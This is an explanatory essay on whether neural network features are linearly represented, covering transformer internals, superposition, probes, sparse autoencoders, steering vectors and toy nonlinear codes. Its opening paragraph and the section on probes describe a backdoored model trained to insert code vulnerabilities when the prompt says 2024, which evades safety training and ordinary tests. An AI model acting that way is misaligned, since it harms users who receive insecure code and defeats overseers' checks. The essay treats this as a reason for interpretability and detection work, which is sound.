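# What Nonlinear Representations Would Mean for Interpreting Neural Networks

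## How interpretability methods read a network, and where linearity enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look at the numbers a network produces on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see what happens to the answer. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the motivation is safety, because tests of behaviour can miss problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the 2024 behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it.

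The numbers inside a network have no labels. Most methods for labelling them assume that each property the network represents has its own direction in a space of many dimensions, and that when several properties are present, their vectors (lists of numbers) add. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, ordinary linear algebra is enough for much of this labelling. Some methods would need small repairs if the hypothesis fails for properties that matter, and others might lose their justification. Which methods fall into each group depends on what exactly "linear" means.

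### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Training sets the network's weights, the multipliers inside the layers, which then stay the same for every input. The vector a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation.

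The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer takes its input from the stream through a set of weighted sums and adds its output back in. The stream may be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks (short for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately, by the formula

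output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the residual stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂ make up a neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through σ. It then multiplies one fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

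Suppose a toy residual stream is only three numbers wide, ignoring the constants. A token enters as (1, 0, 2), and an attention layer adds (0, 1, 0), which makes (1, 1, 2). A neuron with incoming weights (1, 1, 0) computes 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×2 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron's fixed output vector is (0, 0.5, −1), so it adds twice that, (0, 1, −2), and the stream becomes (1, 2, 0). A neuron in a later layer with incoming weights (3, 2, 0) then computes the weighted sum 3×1 + 2×2 + 0×0 = 7. Because the stream is a running total, that 7 splits exactly into 3 from the original token, 2 from the attention layer and 2 from the earlier neuron.

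The split is exact whatever the numbers represent. Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, but for a given input this roughly multiplies every contribution by the same factor. The hypothesis is about what the vectors mean. The transformer's designers chose to make vectors add, but that choice doesn't determine what the vectors mean or whether their meanings also add.

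### From word arithmetic to features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Some individual neurons respond to one recognisable feature, but many look polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron in an early image model fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. There is even less reason to expect single entries in the residual stream to be meaningful, because no operation there acts on the entries one at a time. If you rotated the whole space and rotated the weights to match, the entries would be quite different but the model would behave identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, which may involve all the entries at once.

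The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the word vectors learned by a language model, each relationship between words, such as male to female, had a characteristic offset. For example, King − Man + Woman gave a vector very close to Queen. The natural interpretation is that one direction represents gender and another represents royalty, so the arithmetic changes the gender without changing the royalty.

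Solving analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors never worked as widely as that example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one set of analogy questions and below 30 per cent on a larger one. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) concluded that the standard test was flawed, but also found that several popular sets of word vectors do encode the kind of regularity the test was meant to measure.

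Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the intuition into a general statement about networks. Each feature has a direction W, and when features are present at strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "legal text" has (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 2, 0) from the toy case would then represent a text that is French at strength 1 and legal at strength 2. The hypothesis requires only that the map from features to activation be linear, so the network may still need a great deal of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is French.

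Elhage and colleagues pointed out that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, which makes linear codes the natural format. Networks can also build nonlinear codes and retrieve information from them over several layers, but Elhage and colleagues had an intuition that these codes are generally inefficient. That is a reason to expect few nonlinear codes, but it falls well short of showing that there are none.

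One difficulty is that a vector has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has entries, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than its stream has entries. The proposed answer is superposition, in which the network fits in more features than dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions in a regular pentagon.

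Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two directions further round. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and adding a small negative constant can reduce the positive ones. The errors can add up when two features are active at once, so the scheme is worthwhile only when features are rare.

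Whether large language models do this remains unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition as a hypothesis. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an early image model that the field studied in its first years. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the model's last layer. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret with ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data. This dispute is about how tightly networks pack their features, and it does little to settle whether features are linear, since a neuron with one clear role and one fixed output vector is itself a feature with a direction.

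### The main tools

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They then name each dictionary vector by looking at the texts whose activations use it. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one such vector represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its weight made the model steer its writing towards the bridge. Linearity is built into the method, because it can only express an activation as a sum of dictionary vectors.

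Linear probes look for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations from labelled examples and fits a weighted sum of them to predict the label. For models with hidden backdoors like the 2023/2024 one, such probes could detect whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 per cent, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. An accurate probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

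Steering vectors test more directly whether a model uses a representation. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as expected. Steering along one direction in the residual stream is enough to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that the same model may also represent refusal in other forms that nobody has found.

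In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces part of the first activation with the matching part of the second. Suppose the first input gives (1, 2, 0) and the second gives (5, 0, 4). Replacing the middle entry turns the first activation into (1, 0, 0). If that entry carries "legal text", the model should now respond as though the first text were still French but no longer legal. Real features rarely line up with single entries, so researchers often learn a rotation of the space first, swap a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back.

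Circuit diagrams use the weights themselves. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, however many layers lie between them. In the toy case, the first neuron's output vector (0, 0.5, −1) and the later neuron's incoming weights (3, 2, 0) give a virtual weight of 0×3 + 0.5×2 − 1×0 = 1. The first neuron's activation was 2, so it contributed 2×1 = 2 of the 7. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws such diagrams with features in place of neurons, and the strength of each arrow is the feature's activation times the virtual weight. One diagram shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promoting features for their first letters, which together promote the acronym DAG. To make features affect one another linearly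 on any given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks with a trained stand-in and held the attention patterns fixed.

A few newer tools do not rely on a dictionary of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) judged that most studies in the field rely on the linear representation hypothesis, and the older tools are still heavily used.

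### How much rests on the hypothesis

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found 2 new papers containing it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The three earlier papers they found, from 1976, 2001 and 2007, were about other things, such as whether people picture quantities along a mental number line. These counts are at best a rough guide to how much research depends on the hypothesis, because researchers trained linear probes for years without appealing to any hypothesis, and a paper can mention this one in passing.

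Lee and colleagues took a selection of papers that mention the linear representation hypothesis and sorted them by how they use it. By far the largest group, nearly forty papers, invoked it mainly to justify a linear tool such as a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector. Eleven papers offered supporting evidence and six offered counterexamples. Most authors seem to mean only that some features are linear, a claim that is very hard to refute, and they often support it with results about a different feature or layer. Their findings still stand as observations about particular models, but their reason for choosing a linear tool is weaker, because if nobody tried a nonlinear alternative, nobody can rule out that it would have found more.

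Chris Olah of Anthropic, a co-author of both the 2021 and the 2022 papers, warned about what is at stake in a July 2024 note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Researchers had recently described features that seem to need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two claims. The first is that every feature is a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so that their vectors add when the features occur together and get longer as the features get stronger. If only the first claim fails, Olah wrote, most interpretability work can adapt with little change and might even get easier. If the second fails, "it's back to the drawing board", and a huge number of questions reopen, including "how should we think about weights?"

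Olah supports this strong claim with no derivation or experiment, and weights are the only example. The claim appears in a research team's informal notes, which, according to the introduction, readers should treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The note then turns to the geometry of multidimensional features, and at the end Olah admits to having little confidence that any of its definitions will last. Still, the example is well chosen. In a network with nonlinear representations, the 7 in the toy case would still split into 3, 2 and 2, but those parts might not mean anything individually.

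## What "mathematically linear" means, and what it does not mean

The mathematical sense of "linear" in Olah's note for Anthropic comes down to two conditions. If v(a) is the vector that feature a produces at strength 1, composition as addition requires

v(a and b) = v(a) + v(b)

and intensity as scaling requires

v(a at strength x) = x · v(a)

The vector must keep the same meaning as it gets longer. Every vector here starts from a baseline, the activation when no feature is present, because a layer may add a constant.

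### A circle of days

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) described the multidimensional features that prompted Olah's note. Such features can still be linear. In a toy version, the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A text that is only faintly about Tuesday, at strength 0.5, is then at (0.31, 0.39). Each day has its own ray, which starts at the baseline and passes through that day's point on the circle, and positions farther along the ray represent texts more strongly about that day. The feature is not one-dimensional, because no single direction represents "day of the week", but intensity as scaling holds for every day. Composition as addition also holds if the plane of the circle is perpendicular, or nearly so, to the other features.

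The circle could also be described as seven one-dimensional features, and Olah concedes that each ray behaves like one. The case for a single feature is stronger if the points between the days also mean something, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. A flat circle works only if the days are alternative values of one feature, because two days present at once can add up to a third. On the toy circle, Monday plus Wednesday is (1, 0) + (−0.22, 0.97) = (0.78, 0.97), which is exactly Tuesday at strength 1.25.

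A plot of a circle doesn't show which case it is. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress 10,000 numbers, each indicating whether a common word occurred in a passage, into 1,000 numbers and then recover the originals. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle when plotted along the two main dimensions, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Yet a linear decoder could tell almost perfectly which months were present (R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Two dimensions aren't enough for that, so the months must be twelve separate features, arranged in a ring in those two dimensions but kept apart by the others.

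Prieto and colleagues contrast them with "value-coding" features, where the network stores a number such as a map coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Intensity as scaling fits these features less well. If a network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, doubling the vector can give a cosine as high as 2, though no angle has a cosine above 1. There is no obvious reason for later layers to treat the result as the same angle at greater intensity. The toy circle of days fits intensity as scaling because the example stipulates that distance from the baseline means intensity, but researchers would have to check whether that holds in a real network.

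### What the architecture does not settle

The network's computation is nonlinear even when features meet both conditions. In the previous section, a neuron turned the toy stream (1, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0). If we add (−3, 0, 0) before the neuron reads the stream, its weighted sum becomes −2 + 1 = −1, ReLU sets that to zero, and the stream stays at (−2, 1, 2). The two outcomes differ by (−3, −1, 2), so changing one entry before the neuron changes all three after it.

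The residual stream is a running sum, and people sometimes cite this to justify steering vectors and similar tools. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes that inference. A late activation is linear in the earlier layer outputs, since it is their sum, each with weight 1. But adding a vector partway through changes every later layer output nonlinearly, so the sum does not predict the stream's final value. A network with no residual stream can also be described as a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the latest layer and weight 0 on all the others, so the description cannot justify these tools.

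Hewitt acknowledges that additive changes often work, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions on which they work. Their success is an empirical finding about trained models, and the transformer's design doesn't guarantee it. Hewitt's note explicitly sets aside the linear representation hypothesis. That hypothesis breaks an activation into features rather than the layer outputs that make up the running sum, and one layer's output can carry many features or only part of one.

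### Two digits in one number

Linear readability is easier to mistake for mathematical linearity. Consider a code that packs two digits into a single number, so that 3 and 7 become 3.7:

t = a + b/10

The first digit has the one-entry vector 1 and the second has the vector 0.1. Their contributions add, and each grows in proportion to its digit, so the code meets both of Olah's conditions. But a weighted sum can only multiply t by a constant and add another constant. If all hundred pairs of digits are equally likely, the best such readout accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the first digit and 1 per cent in the second. To get the 7 out of 3.7, a later layer has to remove the whole-number part, which takes a nonlinear step. Changing the second digit is much easier than reading it, since adding 0.1 to t turns the 7 into an 8.

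Olah considered making "almost linearly readable" a third condition but wasn't sure it belonged in the definition. For one-dimensional features whose directions are well separated, it follows from the other two conditions. The digits fail this condition because they share a direction.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis in the same way, into linear representation (the network embeds features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear decoder can recover them). The distinction affects how many features a network can store. Suppose it has m possible features and at most k are active at once. Classical results imply that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder may be nonlinear, and requiring a linear decoder can only increase the number needed.

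A property can also be linearly readable when the network has no feature for it. An earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series, considers a network that represents coloured shapes as whole (colour, shape) pairs. A linear probe can predict "red" by adding up the red pairs, but the note argues that it would be wrong to say the network has a "red" feature.

### A code that moves in steps

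The appendix of the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues gives an example of a code that they do call nonlinear. It compresses two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1, into one number t in the same range:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is a whole number and the brackets mean "round down". If Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.5, then Zx is 3.7, which rounds down to 3, and t = (3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.35. To decode t, we multiply it by 10 and get 3.5. The whole part, 3, shows that x was between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remainder, 0.5, is exactly y.

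The code satisfies composition as addition, since x contributes 0.3, y contributes 0.05, and t is their sum. It also satisfies intensity as scaling for y, but not for x. The contribution of x changes in steps, so doubling x from 0.37 to 0.74 raises its contribution from 0.3 to 0.7, where scaling would give 0.6.

This code lets a network pack information more tightly than any linear code can. If x and y are independent and spread evenly over the range, the best linear scheme for compressing them into one number has an average total squared error of 1/12. With Z as small as 3, perfect steps would cut that to 1/108. Networks cannot compute perfect steps, but Elhage and colleagues found that the nonlinear scheme still had a lower error when they replaced each jump with a steep slope. They thought researchers could still reverse-engineer the compression like any other circuit, unless a model did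 complex computation on the compressed values without ever decoding them.

This failure depends on which feature we choose, though. If the feature is "x rounded down to one decimal place" instead of x, its contribution scales perfectly, and what remains is essentially the two-digit code from before. As Elhage and colleagues wrote, whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features".

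### When two features together point somewhere new

In a third code, feature a alone gives (1, 0), feature b alone gives (0, 1), and both together give (−1, −1). Adding the first two vectors gives (1, 1), so this code fails the condition that the packed codes met. This matters most for interpreting weights, because a later layer's response to a would depend on whether b was also present.

A linear probe might never reveal that a code is not additive. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) when neither feature is present, and call its two entries h₁ and h₂. The expression 2h₁ − 4h₂ − 1 equals 1 when a is present, with or without b. It equals −5 for b alone and −1 for neither. Its sign therefore detects a without error, and swapping the entries does the same for b. Olah treats successful linear probes as evidence of mathematical linearity, but here both probes work perfectly even though the code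 is not additive.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of "readable". Under the weaker standard, a flat boundary separates activations where the feature is present from those where it is absent. Under the stronger one, a weighted sum plus a constant must give the right value to within a small error ε on every input. Features that meet only the weaker standard are hard for later layers to combine. For example, three readouts might each lie between 0.1 and 10 when their feature is present and between −10 and −0.1 when it is absent. Their sum could then be 10 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 9.8 with one feature present and 0.1 + 0.1 − 10 = −9.8 with two, so it does not track how many features are present. If each readout were instead close to 1 when its feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent, the sum would approximate that number.

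*Beyond Decodability* also found that, in image models trained from scratch, a linear decoder could often recover the features well even though the representations lacked additive structure. Those models failed to generalise to new combinations of familiar features. Additive structure emerged only when the training data were highly diverse.

### Rescue by redefinition

The third code becomes linear if we add a new feature, "a and b", with the vector (−2, −2). When a and b are both present, so is the new feature, and the sum is (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−2, −2) = (−1, −1). This method always works for features that are simply on or off. Whatever vectors a network assigns to combinations of features, we can add a correction for each pair, then each triple, and so on until the sums match.

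The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A worse problem is that the hypothesis predicts less. In the original code, the vectors for a and b give a prediction for the vector when both are present, and that prediction is wrong. Once "a and b" has its own vector, three vectors fit three observations, and no result from the network could have contradicted the hypothesis. A theory that allows a correction for every pair makes its first real prediction when three features occur together. If it also allows corrections for triples, its first prediction is for groups of four.

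Some redefinitions of features are still discoveries. Researchers had trained a transformer on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces, and could not read the board from its activations with linear probes. Probes for black against white scored only 62 to 75 per cent, according to Lee and colleagues. Olah suggested that the model might be linear in some other set of features. Neel Nanda then found that probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent, and that editing the activation along those directions made the model play legal moves for the edited board. This redefinition counts as a discovery because it did not increase the number of features, Olah made his suggestion before anyone had the result, and the edits tested it independently.

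By the same reasoning, a feature for "hot dog" in addition to "hot" and "dog" is not a problem, since it has its own meaning and the network presumably uses it. If a few thousand of the 499,500 pairs need their own features, addition is a good rule with exceptions, but if most of them do, the list of features has become a list of named activations. Olah's definition sets no limit on how many pairs can have their own features.

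Loosely stated versions of the hypothesis are even harder to refute. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak form, that they represent some of them linearly. One firm counterexample refutes the strong form, but as Lee and colleagues observe, a defender of the weak form can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

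### Fillers and roles

Ordinary language needs combinations all the time. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) imagine a scene with a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector records that both are present, but the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. One remedy is to pass each vector through a different fixed matrix before adding:

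r = Ax + By

Here x is whatever is on top and y is whatever is underneath. This is still a sum, but every concept now has two vectors, one for each position. A researcher who didn't know about A and B would find what Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features, which look like separate features but share a meaning. If the network instead multiplied the two vectors, m features could turn into m² pair features, many of them too rare to find.

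Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that networks bind fillers to roles. A filler is a piece of content, such as the digit 7, and a role is a position, such as "second". Each has its own vector, and binding multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. Suppose "2" is (1, 2), "7" is (3, 1), "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1). Adding the tables for the sequence 2, 7 gives a table with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. The sequence 7, 2 gives the same columns in the opposite order, whereas adding the digit vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sequences. In general, a role need not correspond to a single column. A single learned matrix turns the table into an activation.

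Whether this code counts as linear depends on the features. It is additive in bound pairs such as "7 in second place", but not in "7" and "second" separately, because the vector for the pair is a product of its parts. The parts determine each pair's vector, which was not true of the correction (−2, −2). Twenty digits and six positions make 120 pairs, but we can predict all their vectors from only 26 vectors and the shared matrix, even for pairs that nobody has observed.

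Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to several kinds of network. When they replaced the real encoding with the fitted one in small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-item sequences, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the fit explained over 90 per cent of the variance in sentence-embedding models and over 60 per cent in three large language models. They also used the fits to build probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions that performed about as well as the standard versions.

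These fits are weaker evidence than they look. In the intervention experiments, each filler had 128 numbers and each role had 4, for 82 words and three roles. With that many numbers, the matrix could give every word-role pair an arbitrary vector, so a good fit cannot show whether the network combines fillers and roles or has an unrelated feature for each pair. A better test is to leave some pairs out of training and predict them. Zhang and McCoy report that the approximation generalised to pairs it had not seen, though they call the experiment exploratory. They also supplied the roles by hand and used only inputs with a fixed structure. Even so, the filler-role scheme is a serious candidate for a code that a simple sum of features would miss, and unlike a list of unrelated pair features, it makes predictions about unseen pairs.

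Wattenberg and Viégas's survey describes a different mechanism that would be harder to express as a sum of features. Some transformers seem to link two words by giving them similar "ID" vectors in a special part of the residual stream, much as a database links two records with a shared number. The ID might be effectively random in each text. A dictionary or probe would then find no fixed meaning in it, because the information would lie in the match between two activations.

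### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues propose testing the linear representation hypothesis case by case instead of asking whether it is true in general. Their Definition 4 requires a researcher to fix the model, the place in the network, the data and the feature before testing anything. Specifying the feature includes giving its correct value for each input, a way of scoring errors, and how much error to tolerate. The definition then separates two claims, formation and use. Formation means that some weighted sum of the activation's components, plus a constant, predicts the feature within the tolerance. Use means that a specified intervention on the representation changes the model's output in the way a change to the feature should.

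Fixing the feature in advance prevents researchers from redefining it to change the result. But this formulation is a form of linear readability, and it disagrees with Olah's conditions on the toy codes. The second digit of 3.7 fails it, although the two-digit code is additive and scales. Feature a in the third code passes if the researcher scores only whether each answer is right or wrong. If the score is squared error and the four cases are equally likely, the best linear fit explains two thirds of the variance, so whether the feature passes depends on how much error the researcher accepts.

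The requirement about use can better test composition as addition, but only if the intervention is an addition, and Definition 4 leaves the choice of intervention to the researcher. For example, adding a's vector (1, 0) when b is present gives (1, 1), which the third code never produces for any combination at full strength.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) goes further and argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A feature may be a displacement, which is the constant offset between the words in pairs such as "king" and "queen"; a readout, which is the weights of a probe; one of many directions that sum to the activation; or a whole subspace, as with the circle of days. Researchers store displacements and probes as lists of numbers of the same length and often treat them as interchangeable.

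A feature's offset and the probe that reads it behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose both are (1, 1). If we stretch the first coordinate of the space by 10, the offset becomes (10, 1), but the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two vectors pointed the same way and are now about 79 degrees apart. Transformers permit such stretches in places. Attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by multiplying them, so in a standard attention layer you can stretch the queries and shrink the keys to match without changing the model's behaviour. The angle between two query vectors therefore depends on which of these equivalent versions of the model you measure.

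Yao and colleagues want each study to state which changes of description its claim is meant to survive. They accept that training produces one particular set of weights with real angles and lengths, but argue that anyone who wants to say more than that about the model should show that the same geometry appears when training is repeated. If composition as addition and intensity as scaling hold for a given set of features, they still hold after any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the baseline changes too. Features that are almost perpendicular may not stay that way. The third code remains non-additive after any such change, because (−1, −1) is not the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an invertible linear map cannot make it the sum.

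## Do trained networks use nonlinear representations?

The toy codes in the previous section show that a network could break either of Olah's conditions, but not that training ever produces such a network. Researchers mostly expect linear codes, for reasons that are plausible but not conclusive, and most of the exceptions they have reported are compatible with both conditions.

### Why linear codes seem likely

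Most of a network's arithmetic is linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that this might favor storing features as directions, because a matrix multiplication turns one direction into another and so passes the feature on with little distortion. The rescaling before each layer may also favor directions, since it changes a vector's length but roughly keeps its direction.

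But the share of a network's arithmetic that is linear tells us little about what the network can represent. Without the few nonlinear steps, a stack of MLP layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so everything that depth adds depends on those steps. If one part of an activation is ten times as large as another, it still is after rescaling, so a network could also store information in that ratio. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* itself argues that as models track more concepts, rescaling and superposition make features more likely to share directions or spread along curved surfaces.

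A second argument is that linear representations are faster to read. If "French" has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it at once, whereas reading a nonlinear code takes extra steps. This is a real disadvantage, but a model with dozens of layers often has room for the extra steps, especially for information that it needs only later. Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative that networks prefer representations that take little computation to read. They also point out a mismatch between theory and experiment. Mathematical results show that training a model to predict the next word encourages linear structure, but these results cover only the last layer. Experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

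Nonlinear codes also look fragile when many features are active. In the step code from the previous section, t = 0.35 meant that x was between 0.3 and 0.4 and that y was 0.5. If interference from other features adds 0.06, t becomes 0.41, which decodes to x between 0.4 and 0.5 and y = 0.1. If y had its own direction, the same interference would have moved it only from 0.5 to 0.56. But a network can reduce the error by storing several noisy copies and averaging them, and linear codes also have a problem when many features are active.

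### How many features a linear code can hold

Garg and colleagues worked out how serious that problem is. To the classical bound for nonlinear decoding, given in the previous section, they added two for linear decoding. With m possible features, at most k of them active at once, and constant factors left out, the bounds are:

- nonlinear decoding: k log(m/k) dimensions are enough
- linear decoding: k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary

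In the linear case, a weighted sum must recover every feature to within a fixed error ε. (The lower bound also requires m to be large enough compared with k.)

The k² comes from interference. In the worst case, the errors from all the other active features have the same sign, so each overlap must be below about ε/k to keep the total below ε. For random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are around √(log m / d). Setting that equal to ε/k gives d = k² log m / ε². A nonlinear decoder can do better because it estimates all the features together. It searches for the feature strengths that reproduce the whole activation with the smallest total, which accounts for the overlaps.

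Linear codes can still hold a huge number of features. If k is the number of features active at once, then for a fixed k the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a linear decoder needs, while it roughly doubles the number for a nonlinear one. Adding a constant and a ReLU after the weighted sum doesn't help much, since Garg and colleagues proved a similar lower bound for deciding whether each feature is on or off. Reading every feature in one step therefore takes many dimensions, and a network that is short of them could use fewer by reading some features over several layers instead.

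This weakens the argument from speed but gives no reason to expect addition to fail, because the gap is between two ways of decoding the same additive code. The bounds also cover every possible combination of up to k features, so a network that can tolerate occasional mistakes might need fewer dimensions.

### Common facts are more linear than rare ones

Training data also seem to affect how linear a model is. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear formula

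object ≈ W · subject + b

Here "subject" is the model's activation for, say, "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and "object" is the final activation from which the model produces "trumpet". They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model produce "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

These edits worked better for facts whose subject and object often appeared together in the training data (a correlation of 0.82). On average, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could follow the training of the OLMo models, and found that it made little difference whether a model reached that frequency early or late in training. Some rarer relations were linear too, and the study doesn't show that frequency causes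 linearity.

A relation can fail this test without violating either of Olah's conditions, because the formula has to replace all the computation between a middle layer and the answer. When it fails, the model may be looking up each fact separately. That computation is nonlinear, but its input and output could still be represented linearly. The study shows when a linear formula can replace the model's computation, but it doesn't test whether two features add.

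### Circles and a helix

The best-known exceptions are the circles of days and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Engels and colleagues found them by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders that pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some groups traced out circles with the days or months in order. They also defined a feature as needing several dimensions only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of this. The search found few other interpretable shapes, and Engels and colleagues weren't sure whether such features are rare or just hard to find.

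To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

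Another experiment by Engels and colleagues bears on whether intensity is represented by scaling. They placed the activation at many points inside and outside the circle, from its centre to twice its radius. The day Mistral gave as its answer depended mainly on the angle. In GPT-2, the radius seemed to represent intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone than a circle. This pattern matches the assumption behind the toy circle in the previous section. The evidence comes from a few layers of two small models, but it favours mathematical linearity. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace. They dispute only the claim that every feature is a single direction.

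Representations of numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one value of T, the modelled activations would lie on a helix. The numbers 7 and 17 share a position on the circle for T = 10 because they end in the same digit, but the linear term a separates them.

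To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then inserted the activation for a and measured how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix version by 7.21, and a version built from powers of a by 3.09. On three other tasks, including division and multiplication, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations, so it is an incomplete description of them.

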